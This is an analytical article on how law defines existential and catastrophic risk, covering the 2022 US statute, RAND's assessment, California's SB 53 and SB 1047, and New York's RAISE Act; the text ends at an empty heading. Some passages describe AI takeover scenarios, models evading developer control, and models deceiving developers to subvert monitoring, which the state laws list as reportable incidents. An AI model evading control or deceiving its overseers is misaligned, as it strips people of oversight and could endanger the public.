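# Existential risk as a legal category: human extinction in statutes, proposals and courts

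## What existential risk means, and what a legal definition of risk does

Existential risk is a term from philosophy for dangers that threaten humanity with extinction or the permanent loss of any good future. The standard examples are nuclear war, engineered pandemics, asteroid impacts and advanced artificial intelligence (AI). For about twenty years, mostly academics used the term. In December 2022, the US Congress put it in a statute, and the U.S. Code, the official collection of federal laws, now defines existential risk as "the potential for an outcome that would result in human ...".

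Congress borrowed the term "existential risk", narrowed it, and attached few legal consequences to it. The statute requires federal officials, chiefly the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency, to assess the risk and report on it. It places no new obligation on a company whose product might conceivably cause human extinction. Most of the later laws that bind AI companies define the harms they cover by deaths, financial losses or effects on society instead. Whether extinction could play a larger role in law depends partly on what the term means and partly on what lawyers need a definition for.

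### The philosophers' definitions

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the term "existential risk" its standard meaning in *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002), which sorts risks by scope (how many people they affect), intensity (how badly they affect each person) and probability. The theft of a car is personal and endurable, while a genocide is local and terminal. Existential risks are both global and terminal. "Terminal" covers more than death, and Bostrom's examples for a single person include a lifetime prison sentence. The definition therefore covers outcomes that would either "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

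Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, which brought the subject to a wide readership, defines existential risks more briefly as those that threaten "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Extinction is the most obvious way this could happen, but Ord also includes a permanent collapse of civilization and a lasting dystopia.

Both definitions require the harm to be permanent. Bostrom classes a Nazi-style world empire that lasts a decade as a horrible but endurable risk, because humanity could eventually recover. Ord likewise excludes new dark ages.

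### A dictatorship that never ends

Suppose one regime takes control of the whole world, and surveillance technology makes it impossible to overthrow. People go on living, working and having children, but neither they nor their descendants ever choose a government again. Bostrom lists a stable, repressive world government among the existential disasters, and Ord describes this kind of outcome as "a world with civilization intact, but locked into a terrible form". Under the US statute, it is not an existential risk, because humanity does not go extinct.

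Such a case would probably count as a global catastrophic risk, a term in the same statute that covers events that "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". But this definition doesn't require the harm to be irreversible, which is the feature that worried Bostrom and Ord, so it also covers a severe pandemic from which the world recovers in ten years.

Greaves (2023), surveying possible definitions in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, finds a decisive fault in an extinction-only definition, at least for researchers: it leaves out other outcomes they worry about that seem about as bad as extinction. These include permanent totalitarian rule and a nuclear war after which the survivors live at subsistence level and advanced civilization never returns. Writers on AI have added less dramatic outcomes. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki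 (2026) describe how people could gradually and permanently lose influence over civilization's direction, without an initial disaster, while remaining alive and even prosperous.

But the wider sense has a serious drawback for lawyers because, as Greaves points out, someone judging the dictatorship shortly after the takeover could not know that it was permanent. It might fall in fifty years, and then it would never have been an existential catastrophe under a definition based on what actually happens. Philosophers can respond by talking about expected losses, but a judge deciding whether a defendant met a statutory test would need evidence about the next several thousand years.

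A definition based on "potential" also depends on whose values determine what counts as potential. *Democratising Risk*, a critique of the field, objects that the field's leading approach does not represent wider human preferences, and that abstract definitions often hide moral assumptions. It proposes separating the study of catastrophe and extinction from the ethics of whether humanity ought to continue. An extinction test roughly does this, because people who disagree about what a flourishing future looks like can still agree on whether anyone is alive.

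Some academics, like Congress, have favored a narrower definition. Arvidsson (2023), in *Safeguarding the Far Future*, a law thesis on the attempts to stop particle colliders, finds Bostrom's definition "rather wide" and narrows it to the premature extinction of humanity. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, propose that the term should primarily mean extinction, because that is what most people in the AI debate are arguing about. Neither choice of definition shows that a permanent dictatorship matters less. The narrow sense is easier to apply, but it leaves such cases to some other term, and extinction is still difficult to define in a legal text.

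### What a definition is for

How precise a legal definition has to be depends on what happens when something meets it.

The 2022 definition is used to direct a study, which doesn't require much precision. If two experts disagree on whether a scenario would kill everyone or nearly everyone, the report can include both views. The definition is somewhat vague, but this did not prevent the Department of Homeland Security from publishing the first assessment, which Pielke (2024), in *Global Existential Risks*, dates to the autumn of 2024.

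A definition matters much more when it serves as a trigger, a condition that creates a legal duty, power or liability once it is met. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act put duties on AI companies with respect to "catastrophic" risks. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds (2026)* summarizes these as risks of materially contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars in damage. Companies have to apply this test to themselves before anything has gone wrong, so round numbers help. These thresholds also make the legal meaning of "catastrophic" much broader than the academic one. *The AI Risk Spectrum (2025)* reserves the word for risks that affect around 10% of the world's population, some 800 million people, which is sixteen million times the number in the two statutes.

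A definition can also grant a power and limit it. The European Commission, the EU's executive, may add new uses of AI to the AI Act's list of high-risk uses, making them subject to mandatory requirements. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) explains that a new use must pose a risk at least equal to that of the uses already on the list. Such a comparison does not have to be numerical, but it must be clear enough for a court to tell whether the Commission has exceeded its power.

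Liability usually applies to harm that has already happened. In *Bindl v Commission*, which Gasiola and colleagues cite, an EU court ordered the Commission to pay €400 to a person whose data it had unlawfully transferred abroad. The case has everything an ordinary claim for damages needs: a victim, a past harm, a defendant who caused it and an amount. After an extinction nobody would be left to sue, so liability would have to attach to the creation of the risk or to some smaller, earlier harm.

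Criminal law requires the most precise definition. One possible legal response Arvidsson lists is making it a crime to create or amplify an existential risk, whether by malice or by mistake. People must be able to work out beforehand what a criminal law forbids, and US courts strike down criminal statutes that are too vague for that. The 2022 wording would be a poor basis for a criminal offense, because a good deal of research in virology, and perhaps in AI, has some "potential" for a terrible outcome if one imagines a long enough chain of events.

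### Five elements of a legal definition of risk

Part of the trouble is the word "risk" itself. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, separates four things that people mean by it: an unwanted event that may happen, the cause of such an event, its probability, and its probability multiplied by its consequences. A drafter who wants to avoid the muddle has five things to settle:

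1. The harm: death, damage to property, the loss of a right, extinction.
2. Its scale: 50 people, a billion dollars, everyone.
3. Its probability, including any minimum probability, a likelihood below which the risk does not count.
4. Its cause: a particular product, say, or a single incident.
5. The period over which to measure all this.

The US definition of existential risk specifies the harm, which also fixes the scale, but none of the other three elements. One of these, the period, appears instead in the U.S. Code's *Report required* section, which calls for expert estimates of the cumulative risk over the next 30 years.

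The most important omission from the statute's definition is how probable the harm must be. Before the first atomic test, some of the scientists involved worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know this was impossible. Bostrom still counts it as an existential risk at the time because, in his view, a risk exists whenever people have some reason, given what they know, to assign the bad outcome a probability above zero. If "potential" in the statute has the same sense, it covers every route to extinction that nobody has yet ruled out. A definition that broad is reasonable for a study, but it would be close to unworkable in a prohibition.

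Even a law that does mention probability can leave it open. The AI Act defines risk as the "combination" of two things: how probable a harm is and how severe it would be. Gasiola and colleagues point out that the first half of this means little until someone fixes the event and the period. Suppose each conversation with a chatbot has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a serious injury, and people hold a billion conversations a year. For one conversation the risk is negligible. The chance of at least one injury during the year, if the conversations are independent, is

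$$1-(1-10^{-9})^{10^{9}} \approx 0.63.$$

A company that wants its product to look safe will prefer to state the risk over a short period. The period matters for extinction too. A constant risk of one in a thousand per year comes to about 3% over 30 years and 9.5% over a century, so the choice of period can decide whether a risk reaches a given minimum probability.

Human extinction has also never happened. Gasiola and colleagues note that a frequentist, who infers probabilities from observed frequencies, may estimate the probability of such an event as zero, while a Bayesian starts from a prior estimate and arrives at a probability above zero. The two can therefore disagree about whether there is any risk to regulate, even when they have the same evidence.

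Then there is the word "combination". The obvious reading is expected harm, the probability of each possible event times its severity, added up over all the events:

$$\sum_E P(E)\,s(E).$$

If risk is probability multiplied by severity, a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people alive is as bad as the certain death of 8,000. If the law also counted a trillion people who would otherwise be born later, the figure would be about a million. When the probability is small enough, the product is close to zero, and the worst outcomes end up in the lowest risk class. Gasiola and colleagues regard this as a blind spot. They argue that the AI Act in effect puts severity first, identifying the gravest harms before their likelihood is considered, if it is considered at all. Their example is the near-total ban on police use of live facial recognition and similar systems in public places,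 which applies without any estimate of probability. Under a severity-first law, extinction would be taken seriously at odds that might be dismissed under an expected-harm law, but there would also need to be some way to rule out claims that are merely imaginable.

The way a legal definition treats cause can exclude many risks. Kasirzadeh contrasts "decisive" AI catastrophes, caused by one overwhelming event, with "accumulative" ones, in which many smaller disruptions weaken institutions until a modest shock causes an irreversible collapse. SB 53 counts only harm from a single incident, so most accumulative harm falls outside it, however many people die.

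### Who decides

Legislatures choose which harm a law covers and at what scale, and sometimes set a minimum probability. They can act on a small chance of disaster if enough members think it worth acting on. Regulators then turn the law's words into estimates, lists and permits. Often the company itself makes the first assessment. Under the AI Act, a provider whose system is on the high-risk list can avoid that classification by concluding that its particular use poses no significant risk. Gasiola and colleagues found no official method for calculating the risk, and warn of "risk hacking", in which firms pick whichever reading of probability or severity suits them.

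Courts get involved last, and only when someone brings a case. That person must have standing, meaning a sufficient injury of their own, actual or threatened. They often seek an injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it. They may also appeal to the precautionary principle, the idea that authorities may act against a serious risk before the science is settled.

The question before the judge depends on whom the plaintiff sues. If the defendants are running a dangerous experiment, the judge may have to assess the danger itself, which may mean weighing physics that few people outside the field can follow. In a suit against a regulator, the judge decides whether the agency considered the risk in the way the law requires. The agency can win without the court finding that the reactor or chemical in question is safe.

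## The 2022 US statute that defines existential risk as the potential for human extinction

The US definition comes from the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, a short statute that Congress passed as part of the annual defense authorization act, which often includes unrelated measures. It is codified in sections 821 to 825 of Title 6 (Domestic Security) of the U.S. Code. Within the Act, the definition of existential risk affects only the contents of a report to Congress.

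### Three definitions and how they changed

The Act defines existential risk, global catastrophic risk, and "global catastrophic and existential threats", which are the hazards officials must assess. Congress changed all three definitions between June and December 2022. The U.S. Senate's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022) contains both the June bill and a Senate committee's August replacement. The Congressional Record (2022) contains a later version, which two senators offered in October as an amendment to the defense bill.

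| Term | June bill | August committee text and October amendment | Enacted text, December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risk | "the risk of human extinction" | "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction" | same as August |
| Global catastrophic risk | the risk of events that would "significantly harm, set back, or destroy human civilization at the global scale" | same as June | the risk of events that would "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale" |
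| Global catastrophic and existential threats | threats that can cause "significant harm or destruction of human civilization at the global scale", or that can "lead to human extinction" | same as June | threats that may cause "systemic failure or destruction of critical infrastructure or significant harm to human civilization" |

Every version gives the same examples of threats: nuclear war, severe pandemics, supervolcanoes, asteroid and comet impacts, abrupt climate change, and intentional or accidental dangers from emerging technologies, though no version mentions AI by name.

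An existential risk in the statutory sense is always a global catastrophic risk as well, because anything that killed everyone would also significantly harm civilization.

Despite its name, the enacted definition of a "global catastrophic and existential threat" no longer mentions extinction or includes the words "at the global scale". The older law to which the Act refers defines critical infrastructure as systems vital to the United States. Read literally, the definition would therefore cover a cyberattack that knocked out the US power grid for three months and affected no other country. Officials would probably interpret the definition in light of its name and exclude such an attack. A literal reading would have little effect anyway, since the definition only determines what they study.

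### Possible reasons for the changes

Senators Rob Portman, a Republican, and Gary Peters, a Democrat, introduced the bill on June 23, 2022. A House bill of the same name followed in July and was referred to a subcommittee the next day, which is the last major action listed for it in ProPublica's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022). On August 3, the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs adopted a substitute text for the Senate bill from Portman and Senator Alex Padilla, which changed "the risk of" to "the potential for an outcome that would result in".

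The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs hardly explained the change. Its report, *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022), mentions only that the substitute "clarified defined terms" and incorporated technical drafting help from agencies. Judging from the wording, one plausible motive is that the June definition was circular, since it defined "existential risk" as a risk of something without saying what a risk is. Replacing "risk" with "potential" avoids the circularity but also removes the only word that hinted at probability.

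The new wording, "an outcome that would result in human extinction", may also cover events that lead to extinction gradually, such as a war that leaves scattered survivors whose descendants die out a century later. The earlier wording, "the risk of human extinction", arguably covered such events too, but less plainly. Nothing in the committee's report suggests the drafters had them in mind.

The later deletions are harder to explain. The October amendment still had "or destroy" in the definition of global catastrophic risk and "or lead to human extinction" in the definition of threats, so both phrases were deleted between October 11 and December 23, when the Act became law. The committee's report, printed on December 13, doesn't explain the deletions because it describes the August text.

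"Or destroy" may have seemed redundant, because destroying civilization is a way of harming it. The new reference to infrastructure seems to reflect the everyday work of the Department of Homeland Security, which may have asked for it. Both explanations are guesses. Congress probably did not mean to remove extinction from the study, because the enacted text still orders an assessment of "global catastrophic and existential risk".

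### What officials have to do

The June bill made the White House responsible for assessing global catastrophic risk. The President would have set up an interagency committee within 90 days, chaired by a presidential representative and a deputy head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). By October the text no longer included this committee and gave responsibility to the Secretary of Homeland Security. Under section 822 of the enacted text, the Secretary and the head of FEMA "coordinate" the assessment with sixteen groups of officials, including the national security adviser and NASA.

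The term "existential risk" first creates work in section 823, which requires a report to four congressional committees. The first was due by December 23, 2023, and another is due every ten years after that. According to the U.S. Code, each report must contain:

- expert estimates of the cumulative risk over the next 30 years, with likelihood and consequences estimated separately;
- an analysis of the most worrying individual threats, with a likelihood for each "where reasonably feasible and credible";
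- a comprehensive list of possible threats, even very unlikely ones;
- an account of what limits the Secretary's ability to assess the risk;
- a forecast of whether the risk will rise or fall significantly over the next ten years.

The qualifier "where reasonably feasible and credible" applies to the individual threats but not to the cumulative estimate, so Congress apparently expected a number, or at least a range, for all the threats together. The statute also requires coverage of even very unlikely threats, which is consistent with its definition of existential risk, since that definition sets no minimum probability.

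The Secretary must also recommend, where appropriate, legislation "to support the evaluation and assessment" of the risk. Congress did not ask for ways to make extinction less likely, though the Secretary could raise them under a catch-all clause for other matters.

Congress narrowed the report as the bill progressed. The June and August versions required a second report, on whether plans to keep the government running would work in a global catastrophe. The October version still had a review of intelligence collection and early warning, and its forecast looked 30 years ahead instead of ten. It would also have required officials to consult experts on global catastrophic and existential risks, including academics. The enacted text instead requires them to consult experts on a list of hazards, which clearly covers a volcanologist but does not guarantee a place for someone who studies human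 extinction in general.

Section 824 deals with the aftermath of a disaster. The Secretary must add an annex to each of the federal interagency operational plans, with a strategy for keeping civilians supplied with basic needs such as food, water, shelter and health care. Planners must assume that several kinds of infrastructure have failed, state and local governments barely function, and the military is fighting elsewhere or otherwise can't help much.

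This duty depends on another defined term, "catastrophic incident", which means a disaster that causes extraordinary casualties, damage or disruption "in an area". It does not depend on existential risk, which makes sense because a plan for distributing food would be useless after human extinction.

Section 824 sets no deadline for the annex. FEMA's head must lead an exercise to test the strategy within a year after the annex is added, and the Secretary must report to Congress within a year after the exercise. If the department never writes the annex, neither deadline takes effect. The June bill was stricter, giving the President one year to produce the strategy.

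### Limits on the Secretary, and nothing for private parties

Section 825 leaves FEMA's emergency powers unchanged. It gives the Secretary no new authority except to coordinate and facilitate the Act's assessments and reports. The October amendment protected FEMA's powers but did not include this limit on the Secretary, so Congress added the limit after that amendment.

If the next assessment put the chance of one company's AI system causing human extinction at one in ten, the Secretary would have to tell Congress, but the Act would not allow the Secretary to inspect the company, demand its test results or order it to stop. Any such power would have to come from another law.

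The Act does not require companies or laboratories to file anything or meet a safety standard, and it sets no penalties. No provision allows a private person to sue. In principle someone could go to court over a missing report, but US courts have generally treated reports to Congress as a matter for Congress.

The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs similarly expected its August version of the bill to have no regulatory impact. It agreed with the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of bills, that the text placed no mandates on the private sector or on state and local governments. These findings apply only to the August version, but the enacted text is, if anything, more modest.

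The definition may have passed easily because its consequences were limited. The committee approved the bill by voice vote, and if the words "potential for an outcome" could have exposed a company to liability, that company would have had good reason to object. This explanation is speculative, but it matters for anyone who cites the Act as a precedent for regulating extinction risk, because Congress agreed on a subject for study and would have found it much harder to agree on a legal test.

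### How RAND applied the Act

The Department of Homeland Security and FEMA assigned the assessment to a federally funded research center that RAND runs for the department. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) examines six hazards: AI, asteroid and comet impacts, nuclear war, climate change, pandemics and supervolcanoes. A RAND newsletter, *Assessing Global Catastrophic Risk* (2024), announced the study on October 31, 2024, about ten months after the deadline for the Secretary's first report. The study informs the government's response to the Act, but its findings are not necessarily the department's policy.

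Five of the six hazards come directly from the Act's list of examples. For "emerging technologies", the last item on that list, the researchers concentrated on AI and on synthetic biology, which they treated as a source of pandemics. Six hazards are not the comprehensive list of threats Congress had asked for, although the researchers looked for unlikely scenarios within each one.

They reviewed the literature by running structured keyword searches of research databases and summarizing the results, using only unclassified material. This works well for asteroids, because astronomers publish their data, but less well for nuclear war, where some of the most relevant information is presumably secret.

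For each hazard, they asked how it could lead to a catastrophe and what the consequences would be. They sorted the consequences into deaths, damage to ecosystems, social instability, and "reduced human capability", which covers losses such as poor health or a lack of control over one's surroundings. The top of their scale for deaths is "billions or more", so a disaster that kills half of humanity can get the same score as one that kills everyone.

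The likelihoods in their summary vary enormously in kind:

| Hazard | Likelihood | Does the summary name human extinction as a consequence? |
|---|---|---|
| AI | "deeply uncertain" | No, but it names human disempowerment |
| Asteroid or comet about 3 km wide | once in about 10 million years | Yes |
| Nuclear war | estimates for this century range from negligible to over 80% | Yes |
| Warming of more than 4°C | under 1% | No |
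| Pandemic | no figure | No |
| Supervolcano | once in about 15,000 years | No |

Only two of the six summaries mention extinction. One is the summary for nuclear war, which allows that severe ecological damage could end the species. In the chapter on nuclear war, however, Willis and colleagues conclude that extinction is unlikely with existing or foreseeable arsenals, though states could conceivably build arsenals large enough to threaten it. Whether nuclear war is an existential risk under the Act therefore depends on the meaning of "potential", which the Act leaves open. Nuclear war qualifies if the word means that nobody can rule extinction out, but probably not if it means a realistic prospect with the weapons that exist.

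### Why the researchers avoided probabilities

The Act calls for estimates of likelihood, but Willis and colleagues chose not to make them the main product, partly because there is little evidence to base them on. AI is new, supervolcanoes erupt very rarely, and the processes behind extreme climate change are poorly understood. In their view, asking expert panels for numbers would not help much when the experts have so little evidence.

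They also doubted that the numbers would be comparable. The figure for asteroids is based on the geological record and telescope observations, whereas a figure for AI would be based mostly on opinion. Presenting both as probabilities would hide this difference. They therefore described how each disaster might unfold, which shows where the reasoning is weakest and where someone could intervene.

This is a reasonable way to inform planners, but it is only part of what Congress requested. For some hazards the 30-year likelihood of the event is easy to work out. The researchers put the annual probability of a supereruption at $6.7 \times 10^{-5}$. If this stays constant, the chance of at least one in 30 years is

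$$1-(1-6.7\times10^{-5})^{30} \approx 0.002,$$

or about one in 500. For an asteroid or comet 3 km wide, the same calculation gives about three in a million.

These are the probabilities of an eruption or an impact, but existential risk depends on whether anyone survives. The researchers had low confidence in most of what is known about how a catastrophe leads to the collapse of civilization or to extinction. They noted that it is generally hard to tell in advance whether people would survive or recover, and therefore whether a risk is existential or only catastrophic.

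It is debatable whether the study satisfies section 823. The Act allows the assessment to omit figures for individual threats when they would not be credible, and it requires the Secretary to explain the assessment's limits, which the researchers did at length. But their summary has no cumulative estimate for the next 30 years, and the Act contains no exception for that. The strongest defense of the omission is that a cumulative estimate would have to include AI and nuclear war, for which published estimates differ so much that the total would depend mostly on which sources were used. Still, a wide range with an explanation would have given Congress more information than no figure.

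### A broader reading of extinction

The researchers also broadened the definition to allow for disagreement about what extinction is. They noted that some research counts humanity as extinct once the population falls below a few thousand, and that philosophers dispute whether people who had uploaded their minds to computers would still be human. Willis and colleagues therefore interpreted existential risk to include factors beyond the number of deaths, such as well-being and the stability of institutions.

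This moves the statutory term back toward the philosophers' wider sense, which Congress had not adopted. It was also unnecessary, because an institutional collapse that people survive already fits the Act's definition of global catastrophic risk, and the report has to cover both kinds of risk.

The researchers also interpreted global catastrophic risk broadly. The Act's phrase "events or incidents" suggests something sudden, but they included slow harms, such as a gradual collapse as AI spreads through critical infrastructure. Since the Act does not quantify significant harm, they also considered a threshold of more than 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage, taken from a paper submitted to the United Nations disaster office. They used it only alongside other measures. A death toll of that size does not necessarily threaten civilization, since cancer alone kills about 10 million people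 a year.

### What the assessment found about AI

The researchers argued that AI differs from the other five hazards because it has no physical force of its own. It mainly makes existing dangers worse, when someone uses it to cause harm or when it fails in an important system. For example, a military program might wrongly report an incoming nuclear strike and prompt a leader to retaliate. AI might also help someone design a dangerous pathogen, but they would still have to make it in a laboratory.

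Willis and colleagues found too little evidence that these effects would lead to global catastrophe within 30 years. They were more dismissive of an AI takeover, seeing "no compelling evidence" that one could occur in that period and describing the scenarios as "thought exercises in philosophical AI circles". They considered the likelihood over a century unknowable.

An AI takeover that people survived would fall outside the statutory definition, as would a permanent dictatorship. The researchers quote the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who joked in 1970 that computers in control might decide to keep people as pets.

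The chapter calls the likelihood of AI catastrophe deeply uncertain, meaning that analysts don't know, or can't agree on, which model or probabilities to use. Under such uncertainty, a lack of compelling evidence for an AI takeover is weak evidence against one. The chapter also reports surveys that gave higher odds than its tone suggests. In 2022, the median answer among 559 machine-learning researchers was a 5% chance that advanced AI would have an extremely bad long-run effect, such as human extinction. The median was also 5% in 2016, and it was 2% in a similar survey in 2019.

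Those surveys were about the long run, so they do not answer Congress's question about the next 30 years. In another study that the researchers cite, 80 participants, 32 of them with expertise in AI, estimated a 5% chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050. This is the sort of expert estimate that Congress requests in section 823, although many participants had studied existential risk and may have been more worried than most. The researchers took the surveys as a guide to what people in AI believe and as a reason for more research.

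These judgments date from 2024, and GPT-4 was among the most advanced models they covered. AI systems have become far more capable since then, so the chapter on AI is now much more out of date than the one on volcanoes. The Act makes no allowance for this and still required a report every ten years as of April 2026, according to the copy of the code in PolicyRisk's *§823 Report required*. Section 821 was still in the code that September, according to PolicyRisk's *§821 Definitions*. Unless Congress changes the schedule, the next report is due in December 2033.

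## California and New York: catastrophe defined by deaths and dollars

California and New York went further than Congress by imposing duties on AI companies because of what their models might do. Both states define catastrophe by casualties and dollar losses, without mentioning extinction, and their definitions cover only incidents in which an AI model did one of a few listed things.

The wording is based on a California bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. A year later Newsom signed a milder bill, SB 53. New York's RAISE Act originally had its own wording, but amendments in March 2026 replaced much of it with California's.

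| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Vetoed September 2024 | In force since January 1, 2026 | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| Defined term | Critical harm | Catastrophic risk | Catastrophic risk |
| Casualties | "Mass casualties", with no number | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries | Same as SB 53 |
| Damage | At least $500 million | More than $1 billion | Same as SB 53 |
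| Time to report an incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Ban on releasing a model that is too risky | Yes | No | No |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |

### SB 1047 and "critical harm"

SB 1047, by State Senator Scott Wiener, dealt with AI models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist", in the words of a June 2024 analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), counts any of the following as a critical harm if a model caused or "materially enabled" it:

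- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- the same amount of harm from a model that, with limited human oversight, does something that would be a serious crime if a person did it;
- other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity.

The last item, which has no counterpart in SB 53, made the definition open-ended. Someone worried about the permanent dictatorship that Bostrom and Ord describe could have argued that it fell under that item.

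The bill applied mainly to models whose training took more than $10^{26}$ computing operations and cost over $100 million. Before training one, a developer would have needed the ability to shut it down completely. From 2026, it would also have needed a yearly outside audit. Most importantly, it could not have released a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of causing or materially enabling a critical harm, which the bill defined loosely. The state attorney general could have asked a court for an injunction, so a judge might have had to decide what chance of mass death was reasonable.

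In his veto message, Newsom criticized the bill for covering only the largest models, regardless of how people used them, when smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. He did not object to its list of harms. He agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but wanted rules based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI systems can do. He asked a group of experts to report on how to regulate them.

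### The clauses of SB 53

SB 53 became law on September 29, 2025, and took effect three months later, according to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the text of the law in AGORA's database of AI laws, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that by building, storing, using or releasing a frontier model, a developer will "materially contribute" to casualties or property damage above the thresholds in the table. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations.

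The definition addresses probability only through the words "foreseeable and material", which the law does not define. Lawyers usually call a risk foreseeable if a reasonable person in the same position would have anticipated it, and material if it is significant enough to matter to a decision. This is stricter than "potential" in the 2022 federal statute, because a disaster would not qualify merely because nobody had ruled it out. But the law sets no probability threshold or time period, so a company that puts the chance of its model contributing to a mass-casualty attack at one in 10,000 cannot tell from the text whether that risk is material.

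A model can "materially contribute" to a catastrophe without being the main cause. If a group makes a chemical weapon with its own money, equipment and staff, but could not have solved a key problem without the model, the model has probably made a material contribution. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the original RAISE Act had a narrower test, which required the harm to be a "probable consequence" of what the developer did. A developer could almost always have argued that a catastrophe was possible but not probable.

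The casualty threshold adds deaths and serious injuries together, so ten deaths and 41 serious injuries are enough. The damage threshold covers intangible property such as data, but not the value of shares. If a cyberattack destroys $300 million of a company's data and its shares lose $5 billion in value, only the $300 million counts. Unlike SB 1047, SB 53 does not adjust its dollar figure for inflation, so the threshold will fall in real terms.

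Under the final law, all this harm must come from a "single incident". *SB 53* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, shows that the bill was broader in July 2025. It covered a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", though the casualty figure was higher, at more than 100. If an AI agent defrauded 100,000 people of $15,000 each, $1.5 billion in total, that would plainly be a scheme under the July wording. Under the final law, the developer could argue that it was 100,000 incidents, each far below the threshold.

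The model must also do one of three things in the incident:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision";
- evade the control of its developer or user.

These requirements apply in addition to the casualties and damage, although the Future of Privacy Forum's summary lists them as alternatives. A model that evades control but could not plausibly contribute to harm on that scale poses no catastrophic risk under the law.

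The July draft counted a model's capacity to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack", but the cyberattack item now applies only if the model acts with no meaningful oversight. If a criminal gang directed a model through an attack on hospitals and 200 patients died, the item would not apply, because people were in charge. The item on evading control has no such condition, and it requires no proof of what the model was trying to do. It is also the part of the law closest to the extinction scenarios that worry people, although a model that escaped control would meet the definition whether it killed 51 people or everyone.

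Three exclusions narrow the definition further. Information from a model does not count if people can get it in a "substantially similar form" from another kind of source. Harm from a model combined with other software does not count unless the model materially contributed to it. The law also excludes risks from lawful activity of the federal government. If the government was using the system lawfully, this probably excludes RAND's example from the previous section, in which a military AI system wrongly reports a nuclear strike and a leader retaliates. That is one of the more plausible ways for AI to contribute to billions of deaths.

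### What a company has to do about a catastrophic risk

Most of SB 53's duties fall on "large" frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Each must publish a framework describing how it decides whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, how it reduces that risk, and how it uses outside assessors. When it releases a model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments. It must also send the California Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of risks from models it uses internally, normally every three months. The state keeps these summaries confidential.

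The law lets companies set their own limits on risk but requires them to comply with those limits. A company could release a model it has found to pose a catastrophic risk, as long as its framework allows this and it describes the assessment honestly. The July draft would at least have required the company to publish its reasons for releasing the model.

All frontier developers, large or not, must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. There are four kinds:

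1. Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer in order to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". Deception during a test designed to elicit it does not count.

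The law also protects certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk. Only the attorney general can enforce the law's other duties. Large developers face penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company in that class.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's later analysis, *SB 53* (September 2025), lists the concessions the legislature made to reduce opposition. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum penalty at $10 million and required large developers to get independent audits from 2030. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

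### New York adopts California's definition

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act on June 12, 2025, according to the Transparency Coalition's *Guide to the RAISE Act*. It set much higher penalties than California's law, up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, only after the legislature agreed to rewrite it. She had reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace all of it with California's law, according to *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, by the policy-tracking firm MultiState. She said the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

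Hochul signed the amendments, contained in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, on March 27, 2026. They copy California's definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word, including the exclusions and the four kinds of critical safety incident. The differences are in enforcement. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of having enough facts to reasonably believe that one has occurred. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, funded by the developers, can issue rules and ask for more information. The amended article has no whistleblower section.

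New York also forbids a large developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The law requires the statement to include names, addresses, owners and contact details, and the office can require more information. Under the law, permission to operate does not depend on how dangerous the model is, although the requirement resembles a license.

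### Why the drafters chose harms they could count

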